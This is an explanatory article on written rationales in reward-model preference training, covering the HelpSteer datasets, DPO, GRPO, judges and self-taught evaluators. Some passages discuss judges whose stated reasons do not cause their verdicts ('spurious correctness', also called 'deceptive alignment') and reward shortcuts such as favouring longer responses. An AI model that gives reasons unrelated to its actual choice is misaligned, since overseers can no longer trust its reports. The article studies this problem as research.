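# Rationales attached to preference comparisons in language model reward training

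## Preference labels, reward models and where a reason can be added

A reward model is a program, usually a language model, that estimates how much people would like a given response to a prompt. Developers use it late in training, when the model they are training already writes fluent text and they want to steer it towards answers people prefer. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the language model being trained is called the policy.

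Most reward models learn from preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two responses and a label marking the better response. The person who chose presumably had a reason, which the label omits, so some researchers attach a written reason, called a rationale. A rationale may or may not help the reward model much, depending on who wrote it and how it is used in training.

### What one label leaves open

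*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), which presents a dataset from NVIDIA, includes some of the worked examples given to annotators. One prompt asks for a list of four things that increase the emission of oxygen, marked with lower-case letters starting from D. Response 1 runs from d to g and suggests planting trees, growing algae, creating green spaces and keeping indoor plants. Response 2 uses capitals, and two of its items are respiration and exercise, which consume oxygen. It is also longer, at roughly 150 words compared with 100 for Response 1. The label marks Response 1 as much better.

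At least three explanations fit that label: Response 1 is more accurate, it follows the formatting instruction, and it is shorter. The justification cites the capital letters and the false claims about respiration, but does not mention length. A reward model trained only on the label lacks this information, and a rule of preferring the shorter response predicts the label exactly as well as a rule of preferring the true one.

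In another example from the same guidelines, both responses explain photosynthesis correctly, but this time the much longer one is rated slightly better for its formatting and additional facts. *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales* (Just, Jin and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point that a longer response may be preferred for completeness in one case and a shorter one for conciseness in another.

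More labels help a reward model distinguish accuracy from brevity, even without written explanations, if enough of the added pairs have a long response as the accurate one. The number of pairs needed depends on how closely the two features go together in the data. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) names length and formatting as features that reward models may over-weight at the expense of content.

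### The Bradley-Terry model

A reward model of the standard kind assigns a number r(x, y) to a response y to a prompt x. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns two such numbers into the probability that people prefer one response to the other:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Write w for the response that won and ℓ for the one that lost. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the average, over all pairs, of the loss

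−ln σ(r(x, w) − r(x, ℓ)).

Suppose the model scores the accurate oxygen list at 2 and the other at 1. The gap is 1, so the predicted probability of the correct label is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the probability would fall to 0.27 and the loss would rise to 1.31. If the accurate list scored 3 points higher than the other, the loss would be only 0.05. The gradient of the loss with respect to the gap has a magnitude of one minus the predicted probability, so pairs that the model gets wrong affect training most, and pairs that it gets right by a wide margin have little effect.

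The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe this as a well-known under-specification, in which two reward functions that differ by an amount depending only on the prompt imply the same preferences. A score therefore has no meaning in isolation. The best NVIDIA model gave benchmark responses scores between −33.5 and 2.65.

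A different kind of under-specification matters more for rationales. If a reward model has two parts, r = a × accuracy + b × brevity, and the winner of a pair is ahead by one unit on both, the reward gap is a + b. A model with a = 1 and b = 0 has a loss of 0.31 on this pair, and so does a model with a = 0 and b = 1. On a new pair where one response is one unit more accurate but one unit less brief, the first model gives that response a 0.73 probability of being preferred, and the second gives it 0.27. A written reason such as "the claim about respiration is false" carries information about a and b separately.

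Annotators can also record how strong a preference is. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA multiplied the loss for each comparison by its preference strength, from 1 to 3, which made their reward model more accurate. In the toy example, though, strength gives information only about the size of the sum a + b.

### From scores to a trained policy

In reinforcement learning from a reward model, the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more likely. The objective is the expected reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the policy and a fixed reference model, normally the policy at the start of training. The divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the reference model's. This penalty matters because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data. Training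 pushes the policy toward whatever the reward model scores highly, including brevity if the reward model has learned to favor it.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the pairs themselves and skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the best policy for the penalised objective implies a reward of β ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)), where π is the policy's probability for the response and π₀ the reference model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the gap. Putting the implied reward into the Bradley-Terry loss gives

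−ln σ( β ln(π(w|x) / π₀(w|x)) − β ln(π(ℓ|x) / π₀(ℓ|x)) ).

With β = 0.1, a policy that has raised the winner's log-probability by 4 and lowered the loser's by 6 has an implied gap of 1, which again gives a loss of 0.31. DPO has the same ambiguity described above, because the label is still the only evidence about why w won.

Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), is a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt. Each response's "advantage" is its reward minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four responses have rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0, their advantages are about +0.58 for each of the first three and −1.73 for the last. Each update makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, with a limit on how far it can go. GRPO uses the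 group average as its baseline, whereas the older proximal policy optimization (PPO) estimates a baseline with a second model, typically about as large as the one being trained. Researchers also use GRPO to train reward models that write text, where the group is several assessments of the same responses.

### Scalar and generative reward models

The reward models described so far are scalar, meaning that each is a language model with an added layer that converts its internal representation of the finished response into one number. A generative reward model, also called a judge, instead writes an assessment in ordinary language and then a verdict, which a simple program extracts. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) observe in *JudgeBench* that the literatures on judges and reward models are gradually converging.

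| | Scalar | Generative |
|---|---|---|
| Output | One number per response | Written assessment, then a choice or score |
| Cost of a judgment | About one generated token | Up to hundreds of tokens |
| Repeated sampling | Normally the same number each time | Varying assessments, open to a vote |
| Open to inspection | The score, and how it moves when the response changes | The same for the verdict, plus the stated reasons |

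The compute figures come from the NVIDIA comparison, and the total grows quickly because reinforcement learning runs the reward model on every response the policy writes. Voting over several samples multiplies it again. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, trained a 27-billion-parameter judge whose average score across several benchmarks rose from 67.9 with one sample to 70.6 with eight. Using 32 samples added only another 0.4. Their judge is pointwise, meaning it scores each response separately, whereas a pairwise judge picks the better of two responses and cannot readily rate one alone.

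Three benchmarks recur in this literature. *RewardBench* (2024) measures how often a model ranks a chosen response above a rejected one, on prompts covering chat, reasoning and safety. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mostly measures how often a model picks the one correct response out of four, on 1,865 prompts in six domains. Guessing scores 25%, and models score about 20 points lower than on the original. *JudgeBench* measures how often a judge picks the objectively correct response in 350 pairs where the wrong response contains subtle errors. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and contradictory answers count as failures.

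Writing reasons first has not guaranteed better verdicts. When Malik and colleagues tested over 100 models in 2025, Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter scalar model, scored highest at 84.1, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted as a judge, scored 79.5. Skywork-Reward-V2 was built for the task and Gemini is a general-purpose model, so the gap is little evidence of what the written reasons contribute. All three benchmarks score only the ranking or the verdict, not any text before it.

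### Five places for a reason

Annotators can add reasons when they label pairs. The NVIDIA project had three to five people label most pairs and explain their choices. This may improve the labels even if no later step uses the explanations. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* that having to give reasons makes annotators compare more carefully. A language model can also write the reason afterwards, often after being told which response won. Such label-conditioned rationales are easy to produce, but a model told that Response 1 won will argue for Response 1 whether or not it could have picked the winner.

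The reason can serve as an extra training target, so the model learns to reproduce it as well as to rank the pair. The rationale-enriched DPO of Just and colleagues works this way.

A scoring layer can take a written critique as input before it produces a score, a design Liu and colleagues call semi-scalar. When they reproduced one such model, using eight samples instead of one raised the average only from 68.5 to 68.8. They attribute this to the scores barely varying even though the critiques changed a lot. This hints that the score may depend little on the critique.

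In outcome-only training, a judge writes its reasons before its verdict but receives reward only for the verdict. On the oxygen pair, a judge that writes "Response 1 is shorter" and picks Response 1 earns the same full reward as one that spots the error about respiration.

Finally, training can reward the reasons themselves. Lai and colleagues give a reward of 1 only when the verdict is correct and a second model finds that the judge's reasons match a reference rationale; otherwise the reward is 0. The judge that cited length would now receive 0. This method requires a reference rationale for every training pair, so reasons collected at annotation become useful again.

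### Three questions about rationales

The toy example suggests that one pair with a reason could replace several pairs without one, provided the reason is correct and the model can connect it to the feature it describes. Just and colleagues report needing up to three times less data than ordinary DPO. But in the NVIDIA experiments, a judge trained to output only the preferred response scored 90.0 on RewardBench, while one trained to write the full human justification first scored 88.1. The NVIDIA researchers caution that their dataset was small and its justifications free-form. They were also training a judge, whereas Just and colleagues were training a policy. The two results need not conflict, but we can't assume that a reason always helps.

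Rationales could also affect bias towards length and style. A rationale about content might stop a model from treating length as a sign of quality. Rationales might also strengthen that bias, because people and language models do cite length and layout as reasons. Just and colleagues noticed that responses became much shorter when the rationales mentioned conciseness, so at least some of the effect on length comes from the particular qualities praised in the rationales. RewardBench was not designed to isolate this bias, but RM-Bench tests robustness to style biases directly, according to the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025).

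The hardest question is whether training on reasons improves judgment or only produces plausible justifications. Lai and colleagues give the example of a user who froze during a presentation. One response offers sympathy and bulleted advice, and the other makes a clinical remark about the amygdala. The judge correctly picks the first, but its reason is that bullet points are easy to scan, while the reference rationale cites empathy. Lai and colleagues use the term "spurious correctness" for a correct verdict with reasons that do not match the reference. Wang and colleagues at Alibaba call it "deceptive alignment", a term that more often refers to a model concealing its aims during training.

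A judge's stated reasons could match the reference without having caused its verdict. The judge could learn that good assessments mention empathy, and mention it, but still choose based on bullet points. Testing faithfulness, meaning whether the stated reasons caused the verdict, requires a different kind of experiment, in which someone alters the response or the stated reason and records whether the verdict changes.

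## Reasons written by human annotators

NVIDIA first used numerical ratings to record why people prefer a response. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HELPSTEER*, argued that existing preference datasets did not specify what made a response more helpful, so a model trained on them could learn to favour long responses just for being long. They had about 200 annotators in the United States rate 37,120 responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Helpfulness had a correlation of 0.85 with correctness and 0.26 with verbosity. Such ratings can show that one response was less correct than another, but not which claim was false. HelpSteer2-Preference, which NVIDIA released in October 2024, adds annotators' written justifications for their preferences.

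### How annotators choose and explain

Scale AI, a company that recruits and manages annotators, had three to five people work on each task independently. Each person first rated both responses on the five qualities above, then picked one of seven options and wrote a free-text justification. Six options run from −3 (Response 1 is much better) to 3 (Response 2 is much better), with no zero. The seventh is for pairs where neither response is valid. In one example from the guidelines, a user asks what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 pm in San Francisco. The responses are 8 pm and 10 pm, but the right answer is 4 or 5 am the next day, so picking a winner would be pointless.

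Wang and colleagues left out a tie option so that annotators would look harder for small differences. Comparing responses seems to reveal differences that separate ratings miss, since annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases where two responses had the same helpfulness score.

NVIDIA's guidelines also rank the grounds for a preference, with instruction following first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. Annotators who considered two responses tied on everything else had to prefer the shorter one. Some of the reasons in the data, including some that cite brevity, therefore repeat the guidelines.

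### Agreement before and after filtering

Annotators rarely all give a pair the same rating, so NVIDIA reduced each set of annotations to one label. It kept the three most similar annotations, averaged them and rounded to the nearest whole number. If those three differed by more than two points, it excluded the pair.

If four annotators score a pair −3, −1, 2 and 3, the closest three scores are −1, 2 and 3. These span four points, so the pair is discarded. If the scores were −3, 1, 2 and 2 instead, the closest three would be 1, 2 and 2, which average 1.67 and round to 2. The pair would enter the dataset as a clear preference for Response 2, and the label would not show that one annotator thought Response 1 was much better.

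The limit on spread removed 10% of pairs. Of the rest, 22% had an average that rounded to 0 (as with −1, −1 and 1), and NVIDIA also excluded these from training. That left 7,118 pairs, about 70% of the original.

Wang and colleagues measured agreement with quadratic-weighted Cohen's κ, which is 0 when annotators agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. It penalises large disagreements much more heavily than small ones. κ was 0.489 on the raw annotations. It rose to 0.843 after NVIDIA dropped outlying annotations and pairs whose annotations were widely spread, and to 0.878 after it also removed the near-ties.

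Much of that rise comes from discarding annotations that disagree. Suppose five annotators choose between two responses by tossing coins. At least three coins must land on the same side, so the three most similar annotations always match, and measured agreement is perfect even though the choices are random. The effect is weaker in the real data because annotators also record how strong the preference is, and tasks with only three annotators have no outlier to drop. Still, 0.878 measures agreement among annotations that NVIDIA selected because they were similar. The raw figure of 0.489 better reflects how much two people agree when both have read the same pair and must explain their preferences.

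Filtering made the reward model more accurate. NVIDIA's scalar model scored 93.7 on RewardBench with the filtered data. Restoring the pairs with widely spread annotations lowered the score to 92.7, and averaging over all annotations instead of the closest three lowered it to 92.3. At least some of the discarded data was probably noise, but some may have reflected honest disagreement, for instance between someone who cares most about accuracy and someone who cares most about clarity. Written reasons would be especially informative for those pairs, but the training set excludes the pairs.

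### What people write

NVIDIA gave annotators little guidance on writing justifications beyond asking them to call the responses "@Response 1" and "@Response 2". The average justification was about four sentences and 483 characters long. Nearly all (97.8%) mentioned both responses, so most annotators compared them.

Most justifications say which response is better, in a sentence such as "@Response 1 is better than @Response 2". This statement appears only at the start in 57.6% of justifications, at both the start and the end in 27.5%, and only at the end in 7.3%. NVIDIA separated the statement from the rest of the explanation, which it calls the elaboration, and deleted duplicate statements and openers such as "Therefore". It discarded the 7.6% of justifications without a statement, because a language model asked to rewrite them might have made things up. In some of these, the annotators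 had written that the two responses were equally good, although the scale had forced them to choose. The cleaned collection has 24,698 justifications, with up to three per pair.

It is unclear how often annotators cite each quality. Wang and colleagues counted the justifications that contain keywords for each quality, and also had a language model classify each text. Some months later, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025, *HelpSteer3-Preference*) applied the same keyword lists to the older dataset and got much higher figures, but did not explain the difference.

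| Quality mentioned | Keywords, 2024 | Language model, 2024 | Keywords, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 11.0% | 77.5% | 39.2% |
| Correctness | 12.9% | 61.4% | 67.7% |
| Coherence | 3.5% | 30.3% | 66.5% |
| Verbosity | 4.0% | 23.6% | 46.5% |
| Complexity | 0.6% | 8.0% | 17.1% |

The 2024 keyword figures are probably too low. The list for correctness includes "correct", "wrong", "missing", "information" and 17 other words. It would be odd if 87% of these roughly 100-word comparisons of two answers used none of them. For verbosity, annotators mention length and detail almost never or nearly half the time, depending on which count is used. The verbosity keywords include "detailed" and "comprehensive", so a match may be praise for content.

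The language model also looked for 24 other qualities. It found matters of style, such as friendliness or humour, in 5.9% of justifications, and signs of sycophancy, such as agreeing with the user's beliefs, in 1.4%. Earlier research had found that such qualities substantially influence human judgments. Wang and colleagues take the low figures as a sign that their guidance kept annotators focused on substance. But people may not notice that a friendly tone has influenced them, or may leave it out when the guidelines tell them to judge on other grounds. The justifications are therefore good evidence of which reasons annotators consider acceptable, but weaker evidence of why they made their choices.

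### Training a judge on the justifications

NVIDIA used the justifications to train a judge from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. The judge received a prompt, two responses and the question of which was better, and learned to reproduce a human-written elaboration followed by a statement of the winner. The training loss was cross-entropy, the average of −ln p over the tokens of the human text, where p is the probability the model gives each token.

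The standard version used up to three justifications per pair and included each pair twice, once in each response order. NVIDIA then removed one component at a time. RewardBench's overall score is the mean of its four category scores. Chat compares good responses with bad ones, Chat-Hard compares great responses with good ones, Safety covers refusals, and Reasoning covers mathematics and code.

| Model | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
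|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, no training on these pairs | 84.0 | 97.2 | 70.2 | 82.8 | 86.0 |
| Judge, full justifications | 88.1 | 94.4 | 82.2 | 90.9 | 84.9 |
| – one justification per pair | 86.1 | 96.1 | 71.7 | 89.5 | 87.2 |
| – no reversed pairs | 86.8 | 95.8 | 76.1 | 89.5 | 86.0 |
| – statement without elaboration | 88.4 | 96.4 | 78.7 | 93.4 | 85.3 |
| Judge, label only | 90.0 | 96.1 | 80.0 | 93.1 | 90.9 |
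| Scalar, ordinary Bradley-Terry loss | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Scalar, loss weighted by strength | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Scalar, weighted, trained on ratings first | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

Training on full justifications raised the original model's score by about four points, but training on the label alone raised it by six. The scalar models scored higher than any judge. The scalar model that scored 93.7 was first trained to predict helpfulness ratings, so the ones that scored 91.5 and 92.7 are the fairer comparison.

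Using one justification per pair instead of three lowered the score by two points, with nearly all of the drop coming from Chat-Hard. Wang and colleagues think that several justifications expose the model to more ways of reasoning towards the same choice. Removing the reversed pairs lowered the score by 1.3 points, which they attribute to position bias, since annotators had preferred Response 2 somewhat more often than Response 1 (41.6% against 36.5%). Dropping the elaborations made almost no difference.

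A gap of 0.3 points is too small to interpret, because RewardBench has 2,985 comparisons and therefore a sampling error of at least half a point. NVIDIA also used RewardBench scores to choose which checkpoint of each model to report, so all the figures are probably a little high.

Wang and colleagues suggest that judges may perform worse than scalar models because their task is harder, since a judge implicitly has to score both responses and then compare them. They also suggest that training on labels alone may work better than training with justifications because the model can work out for itself why one response is better, and this is more effective than relying on human explanations.

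The Reasoning category accounts for 1.5 points of the 1.9-point gap between label-only training and training on full justifications. NVIDIA had excluded coding prompts from this dataset, so annotators wrote no explanations of why one program is better than another. After training on their justifications, the judge was slightly worse at Reasoning than the model it started from. In Chat-Hard, the category Wang and colleagues consider closest to the purpose of their data, full justifications scored higher than label-only training (82.2 against 80.0). This 2.2-point lead in one category is weak evidence that reasons help, but the experiment does not show that they hurt in the domain they came from.

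The version without elaborations also casts some doubt on the idea that human reasoning misled the judge. It names the winner before giving any explanation, so a bad explanation can't have caused a wrong choice, yet it scored 1.6 points below the label-only judge. The loss function might account for this. When the target is a label, the whole loss concerns which response won, but when it is a 100-word justification, the loss averages over more than 100 tokens, only one or two of which indicate the winner. The model can therefore reduce the loss a lot by imitating how annotators write. NVIDIA did not try giving the deciding token more weight, which would be a simple test of this explanation.

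About 85% of annotators stated the winner first and then defended it. NVIDIA moved the statement of the winner to the end, so the judge learned to produce the defence first, as though it had led to the decision. A defence may leave out what the annotator weighed before choosing.

Wang and colleagues say that a dataset of a different size or domain, or one with more structured guidance for annotators, could lead to different conclusions. Their dataset had only about 6,600 tasks, all from general domains. The numerical ratings gave a similar result, though. A scalar model that learned all five ratings scored 92.4, and one that learned only helpfulness scored 93.0.

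### The 2025 datasets

NVIDIA's next project, described in *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), collected two kinds of text about the same prompts and responses. The longer kind is a critique of one response. Annotators were asked to write 50 to 250 words, to begin with a phrase such as "The response is mostly helpful", and not to refer to the other response. They could look at both responses before finalising their critiques, which was meant to stop them from being too harsh about minor flaws. The dataset has critiques of 81,642 responses, from more than 7,000 annotators in over 80 countries.

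Unlike the 2024 justifications, NVIDIA used these critiques to train one model that writes feedback and another that revises a response to follow it. People who revised responses by hand did not always follow the feedback. Early on, many changed what they personally thought was wrong, and NVIDIA had some of those tasks redone.

The shorter kind of text is a rationale for the choice between the two responses. HelpSteer3-Preference has 40,476 pairs, more than four times as many as its predecessor, and over 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions took part. Annotators for science and technology needed a relevant degree, and those for code needed experience as software engineers. A second company, Translated, supplied fluent speakers for the multilingual pairs. The dataset covers 14 programming languages, most often Python, and 13 natural languages, most often Chinese, but all the rationales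 are in English.

| Subset | Pairs | κ | Mean length of reason | Mention correctness | Mention verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | 0.896 | 228 characters | 49.4% | 31.3% |
| Science and technology | 4,918 | 0.894 | 223 characters | 62.4% | 33.5% |
| Code | 8,857 | 0.897 | 247 characters | 55.1% | 38.0% |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | 0.857 | 144 characters | 41.9% | 21.7% |

The rules for written reasons were much stricter than in 2024. Each reason had to be one or two complete sentences, with 10 to 50 words in total. It had to open with the verdict and its strength, as in "@Response 1 is slightly better than @Response 2", and avoid lists, links, vague claims and the first person. Annotators could search the internet to check facts but could not use language models.

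The annotators' instructions again shaped their reasons. NVIDIA told the code annotators to check whether programs had enough comments, and Wang and colleagues suggest that this is why verbosity comes up most often in the code subset.

The κ values were calculated after the same kind of filtering as before, so they have the same weakness. Wang and colleagues attribute them to strict recruitment, quality control and the removal of outliers, and do not claim that writing reasons contributed. Labels from Scale AI's annotators cluster around "better" in either direction, while those from Translated's annotators cluster around a tie. Scale AI may train its annotators to give stronger judgments, or the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so the responses differed less.

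These short, structured reasons would let researchers repeat the 2024 experiment with more data and more guidance for annotators. NVIDIA did not do this in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, where it trained the generative reward models on the rankings and helpfulness scores but not on the written reasons. Later researchers split such reasons into separate points and rewarded judges for matching them.

Collecting reasons takes a lot of work, although Wang and colleagues give no price per label. The 24,698 justifications in the 2024 dataset total about 2.5 million words. At an assumed 40 words a minute, that is around 1,000 hours of typing, on top of the reading and fact-checking that a careful label needs anyway. Reasons in the 2025 dataset are less than half as long on average, but the same project also asked annotators for a full critique of each response.

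### Other datasets with human comments

Wang and colleagues describe HelpSteer2-Preference as, to their knowledge, the first openly released general-domain preference dataset with human-written justifications. They base this claim on their own review of earlier datasets. In that review, Anthropic's HH-RLHF (2022), which has over 160,000 human comparisons, appears only as a set of labels. UltraFeedback (2023) has short rationales, but GPT-4 wrote them, and each explains a rating of a single response. The claim covers only open, general-domain datasets, so comments on summaries alone or in a company's private data would not contradict it.

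Researchers outside NVIDIA have also begun to add annotators' rationales to preference labels, according to *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025). That paper instead records how people read the two responses before they choose. In one example, a user asks for interesting flavourings to mix into beef patties. The annotator's gaze settled on an odd phrase about mayonnaise being "used as a weapon", in the response they later chose. Reading data can't show whether the phrase amused the annotator or put them off, but it can show that they noticed something they might leave out of a written reason.

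### Whether writing a reason improves the label

Wang and colleagues at Alibaba assert that people judge more carefully when they have to explain themselves, which is plausible. Neither NVIDIA preference dataset tests this directly, because every annotator had to write a reason. Raw agreement was 0.489, so the requirement did not produce strong agreement, but agreement might have been lower without it.

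In an NVIDIA comparison, training on the preference labels raised a scalar model's RewardBench score from 93.0 to 93.7, while training on labels derived from the separate helpfulness ratings left it at 92.9. The difference is more likely to come from asking people to compare the responses directly than from asking them to write a justification, because the same annotators gave the ratings and the preferences in a single task that ended with a justification.

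There is better evidence that reasons help to find doubtful labels. When an annotator picks a winner but writes that both responses are equally good, the text shows a tie that the label doesn't record. A project manager could use such contradictions to correct labels or retrain annotators, even if writing reasons doesn't improve anyone's judgment. Writing reasons could make some labels worse if it leads annotators to give more weight to features that are easy to describe, such as a missing list.

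A direct test of whether writing reasons improves annotators' choices would randomly assign annotators to two groups, give both the same pairs, ask only one group for reasons, and compare agreement within each group before any filtering. Annotators might agree only because they rely on the same superficial feature, so some pairs should include an objectively correct response to measure accuracy as well.

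## Reasons written by language models

A language model can write a reason in seconds, so researchers who want reasons for tens of thousands of pairs often have a model write them. The methods differ mainly in what information about the label the model is given and in whether the reasons are checked.

| Method | What the model sees besides the prompt and responses | What the researchers keep | Cost | Errors that survive |
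|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge freely | Scoring instructions only | Everything | One or a few generations | Wrong verdicts and bad reasons |
| Explain a given winner | The label | Everything | One generation | Wrong labels, now with an argument attached |
| Judge, then filter | Nothing; the label is for checking | Judgments with the right verdict | Many generations per pair | Bad reasons for right verdicts |
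| Hint after a failure | The label, if the first attempt was wrong | Explanations that end in the right answer | One or two generations per round | Arguments worked out backwards, mostly on hard cases |
| Merge human reasons | Several annotators' reasons | One combined text | Human annotation plus one generation | Lost disagreements and invented links |

### GPT-4's comments in UltraFeedback

In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected 63,967 instructions and had four models, drawn from a pool of 17, respond to each. GPT-4 then scored each of the 255,864 responses from 1 to 5 on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and wrote a short rationale for each score. It saw all four responses to an instruction together, with a description of what each score means. GPT-4 also wrote a critique of about 143 tokens for each response, seeing one response at a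 time, with instructions to act as a tutor and suggest improvements instead of giving the answer. The critiques total about 37 million tokens, roughly eleven times as much text as NVIDIA's 2024 justifications.

One published example is a question about the best time to take vitamin D supplements. The shortest reply, from the open model Falcon-40B, scored 3 for instruction following because it lacked detail. GPT-4's own reply scored 4 for the same reason, and two longer replies scored 5. The rationales for both top scores include praise for the advice to consult a health professional. But all four replies include that advice, so it can't explain why two of them scored higher.

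Cui and colleagues had no labels to check GPT-4's verdicts against, so they asked three students to compare 400 pairs of responses. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time, about as often as the students agreed with each other (54.7% to 58.1%). Chance agreement would be 33% because ties were allowed. These figures cover only GPT-4's verdicts, because the students did not assess its rationales.

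### Telling the model which response won

To produce label-conditioned rationales, Just and colleagues showed open models of 8 billion parameters or fewer the user's request and both responses, told them which response was preferred, and asked why it was better. They asked for either general rationales, which name qualities such as clarity, or detailed ones, which point to particular parts of the responses. The method takes one short generation per pair and has no step for rejecting bad rationales.

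The two shorter vitamin D replies show the difficulty, since a model could justify either one as the winner. Falcon's reply recommends the morning or afternoon. GPT-4's recommends a meal containing healthy fats and adds that mornings may be better for sleep. A model told that GPT-4's reply won could write, "It explains that taking vitamin D with fat improves absorption, which the other response leaves out." If told that Falcon's reply won, it could write, "It gives a direct answer in its first sentence, while the other response begins by saying that the best time varies."

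Both rationales are fluent and describe the replies accurately. They differ on whether the advice on food matters more than a direct answer, and only the label determined which position each one took. If the annotator clicked the wrong button, the model would write an equally convincing rationale for the wrong label.

In their theoretical analysis, Just and colleagues treat a rationale as most informative when it always supports the response labeled as better. A label-conditioned rationale meets this condition almost automatically, because the model was told which response to support, so it is not evidence that the label is right. It may still help training by naming the feature that mattered, and shuffled or reversed rationales did much worse in their experiments.

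### Keeping only judgments with the right verdict

Researchers can instead hide the label while the model judges. The model writes its reasons and a verdict, and a program discards the judgment if the verdict disagrees with the label. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used this filter on arithmetic, commonsense questions and school mathematics. *Generative Reward Models* (2024) describes the filter as background to a method for training judges, and notes that it requires correct answers but no reference rationales.

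The filter is a better test than asking the model to defend the winner, because the model has to reach the verdict without being told which reply won. But like outcome-only training, the filter doesn't check the reason. If GPT-4's vitamin D reply is the labelled winner, a judgment passes whether the model chose that reply for being longer or for its advice about fat.

Zelikman and colleagues show that training on the surviving text approximates reinforcement learning with the gradient

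Σ E[ 1(ŷ = y) ∇ ln p(ŷ, r̂ | x) ].

Here x is the question, r̂ the model's reasons, ŷ its answer and y the correct answer. The term 1(ŷ = y) is 1 if the answers match and 0 otherwise. It multiplies the joint gradient for the reasons and the answer, so a correct answer makes the reasons before it more likely, regardless of their content.

A simple model gives a sense of how many bad reasons survive. Suppose a fraction q of judgments have sound reasons and always reach the right verdict, while the rest have unsound reasons and are right with probability h. The share of surviving judgments with unsound reasons is then

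(1 − q)h / (q + (1 − q)h).

If 40% of the reasons are unsound and their judgments are random guesses between two answers, the filter lowers the unsound share to 25%. With five possible answers, the guesses would be right only 20% of the time and the share would fall to 12%. If the unsound reasons instead follow a rule like "pick the longer response" that is right 70% of the time, the share falls only to 32%. The filter works least well on shortcuts that usually give the right answer, which are also the ones a judge is most likely to learn.

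Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge that binary decisions, which include preference comparisons, "yield many poor rationales", and they call filtering them an open problem. Drawing more samples doesn't solve this and can make it worse, because the model is more likely to match the label by chance on pairs it can't judge reliably. A judge that guesses at random 15 times per pair will match the label at least once on all but one in 32,768 pairs, on average.

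### Self-Taught Evaluators

In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta (2024) combined this filter with labels that no human had supplied. They created each pair by deliberately making one response worse. A model first answered a real user's instruction. It then wrote a closely related instruction with a different meaning, and a good answer to that one. For the earlier prompt about things that increase the emission of oxygen, the altered instruction might ask for things that consume oxygen. A good answer to the altered instruction would not answer the original one, so it would become the losing response in the pair.

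The team used Mixtral, an open model, to select 20,582 instructions that call for reasoning and to write both responses to each. A judge produced 15 judgments for each pair, with the winning response randomly placed first or second. The team discarded judgments with the wrong verdict and kept one of the rest at random. If all 15 were wrong, it dropped the pair. It also balanced the number of verdicts for the first and second responses.

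The surviving judgments became training data for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, with the loss applied only to the judgment text. Mixtral generated the judgments for the first round, and the Llama judge trained in the previous round generated them for each later one. Every round of training started from the original Llama. Each round generated about 309,000 judgments, which yielded at most 20,582 training examples.

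The table gives RewardBench scores, including those of a judge that Wang and colleagues at Meta trained the same way on pairs labelled from HelpSteer2's human ratings.

| Judge | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 75.4 | 97.6 | 58.9 | 69.2 | 78.5 |
| Constructed pairs, round 1 | 83.9 | 98.3 | 69.0 | 85.7 | 82.6 |
| Constructed pairs, round 4 | 87.7 | 98.0 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 82.2 |
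| Constructed pairs, round 5 | 88.3 | 96.6 | 84.2 | 91.5 | 81.0 |
| Human ratings, round 1 | 85.6 | 96.9 | 70.0 | 88.8 | 86.7 |
| Human ratings, round 4 | 87.0 | 94.1 | 77.2 | 91.6 | 85.1 |

A majority vote over 32 judgments raised the best score to 88.7. The paper's main comparison is between 88.3 for constructed pairs after five rounds of training and 85.6 for human ratings after only one. With equal training, human ratings were ahead by 1.7 points after one round, and constructed pairs were ahead by 0.7 after four, a gap close to the benchmark's sampling error. Constructed pairs still did about as well as some 10,000 human annotations, which is impressive. The judge wrote its own reasons in both cases, so the experiment compares sources of labels and provides little evidence about how human and synthetic reasons differ.

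The gains were much smaller on comparisons that people had judged. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations with human preferences, the judge's agreement with people rose from 77.8% to 78.9% over five rounds. On held-out HelpSteer2 pairs, its accuracy rose from 65.5% to 71.0%, or from 56.5% to 60.6% if it had to give the same verdict in both response orders. The constructed pairs train a judge to detect when a response answers the wrong question. This may help less when both responses answer the right question and people disagree about which is better.

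How the team made the worse response also mattered. Asking a model for a bad answer led to a score of 80.7 after one round, compared with 83.8 for the altered instruction, perhaps because openly bad answers are too easy to spot.

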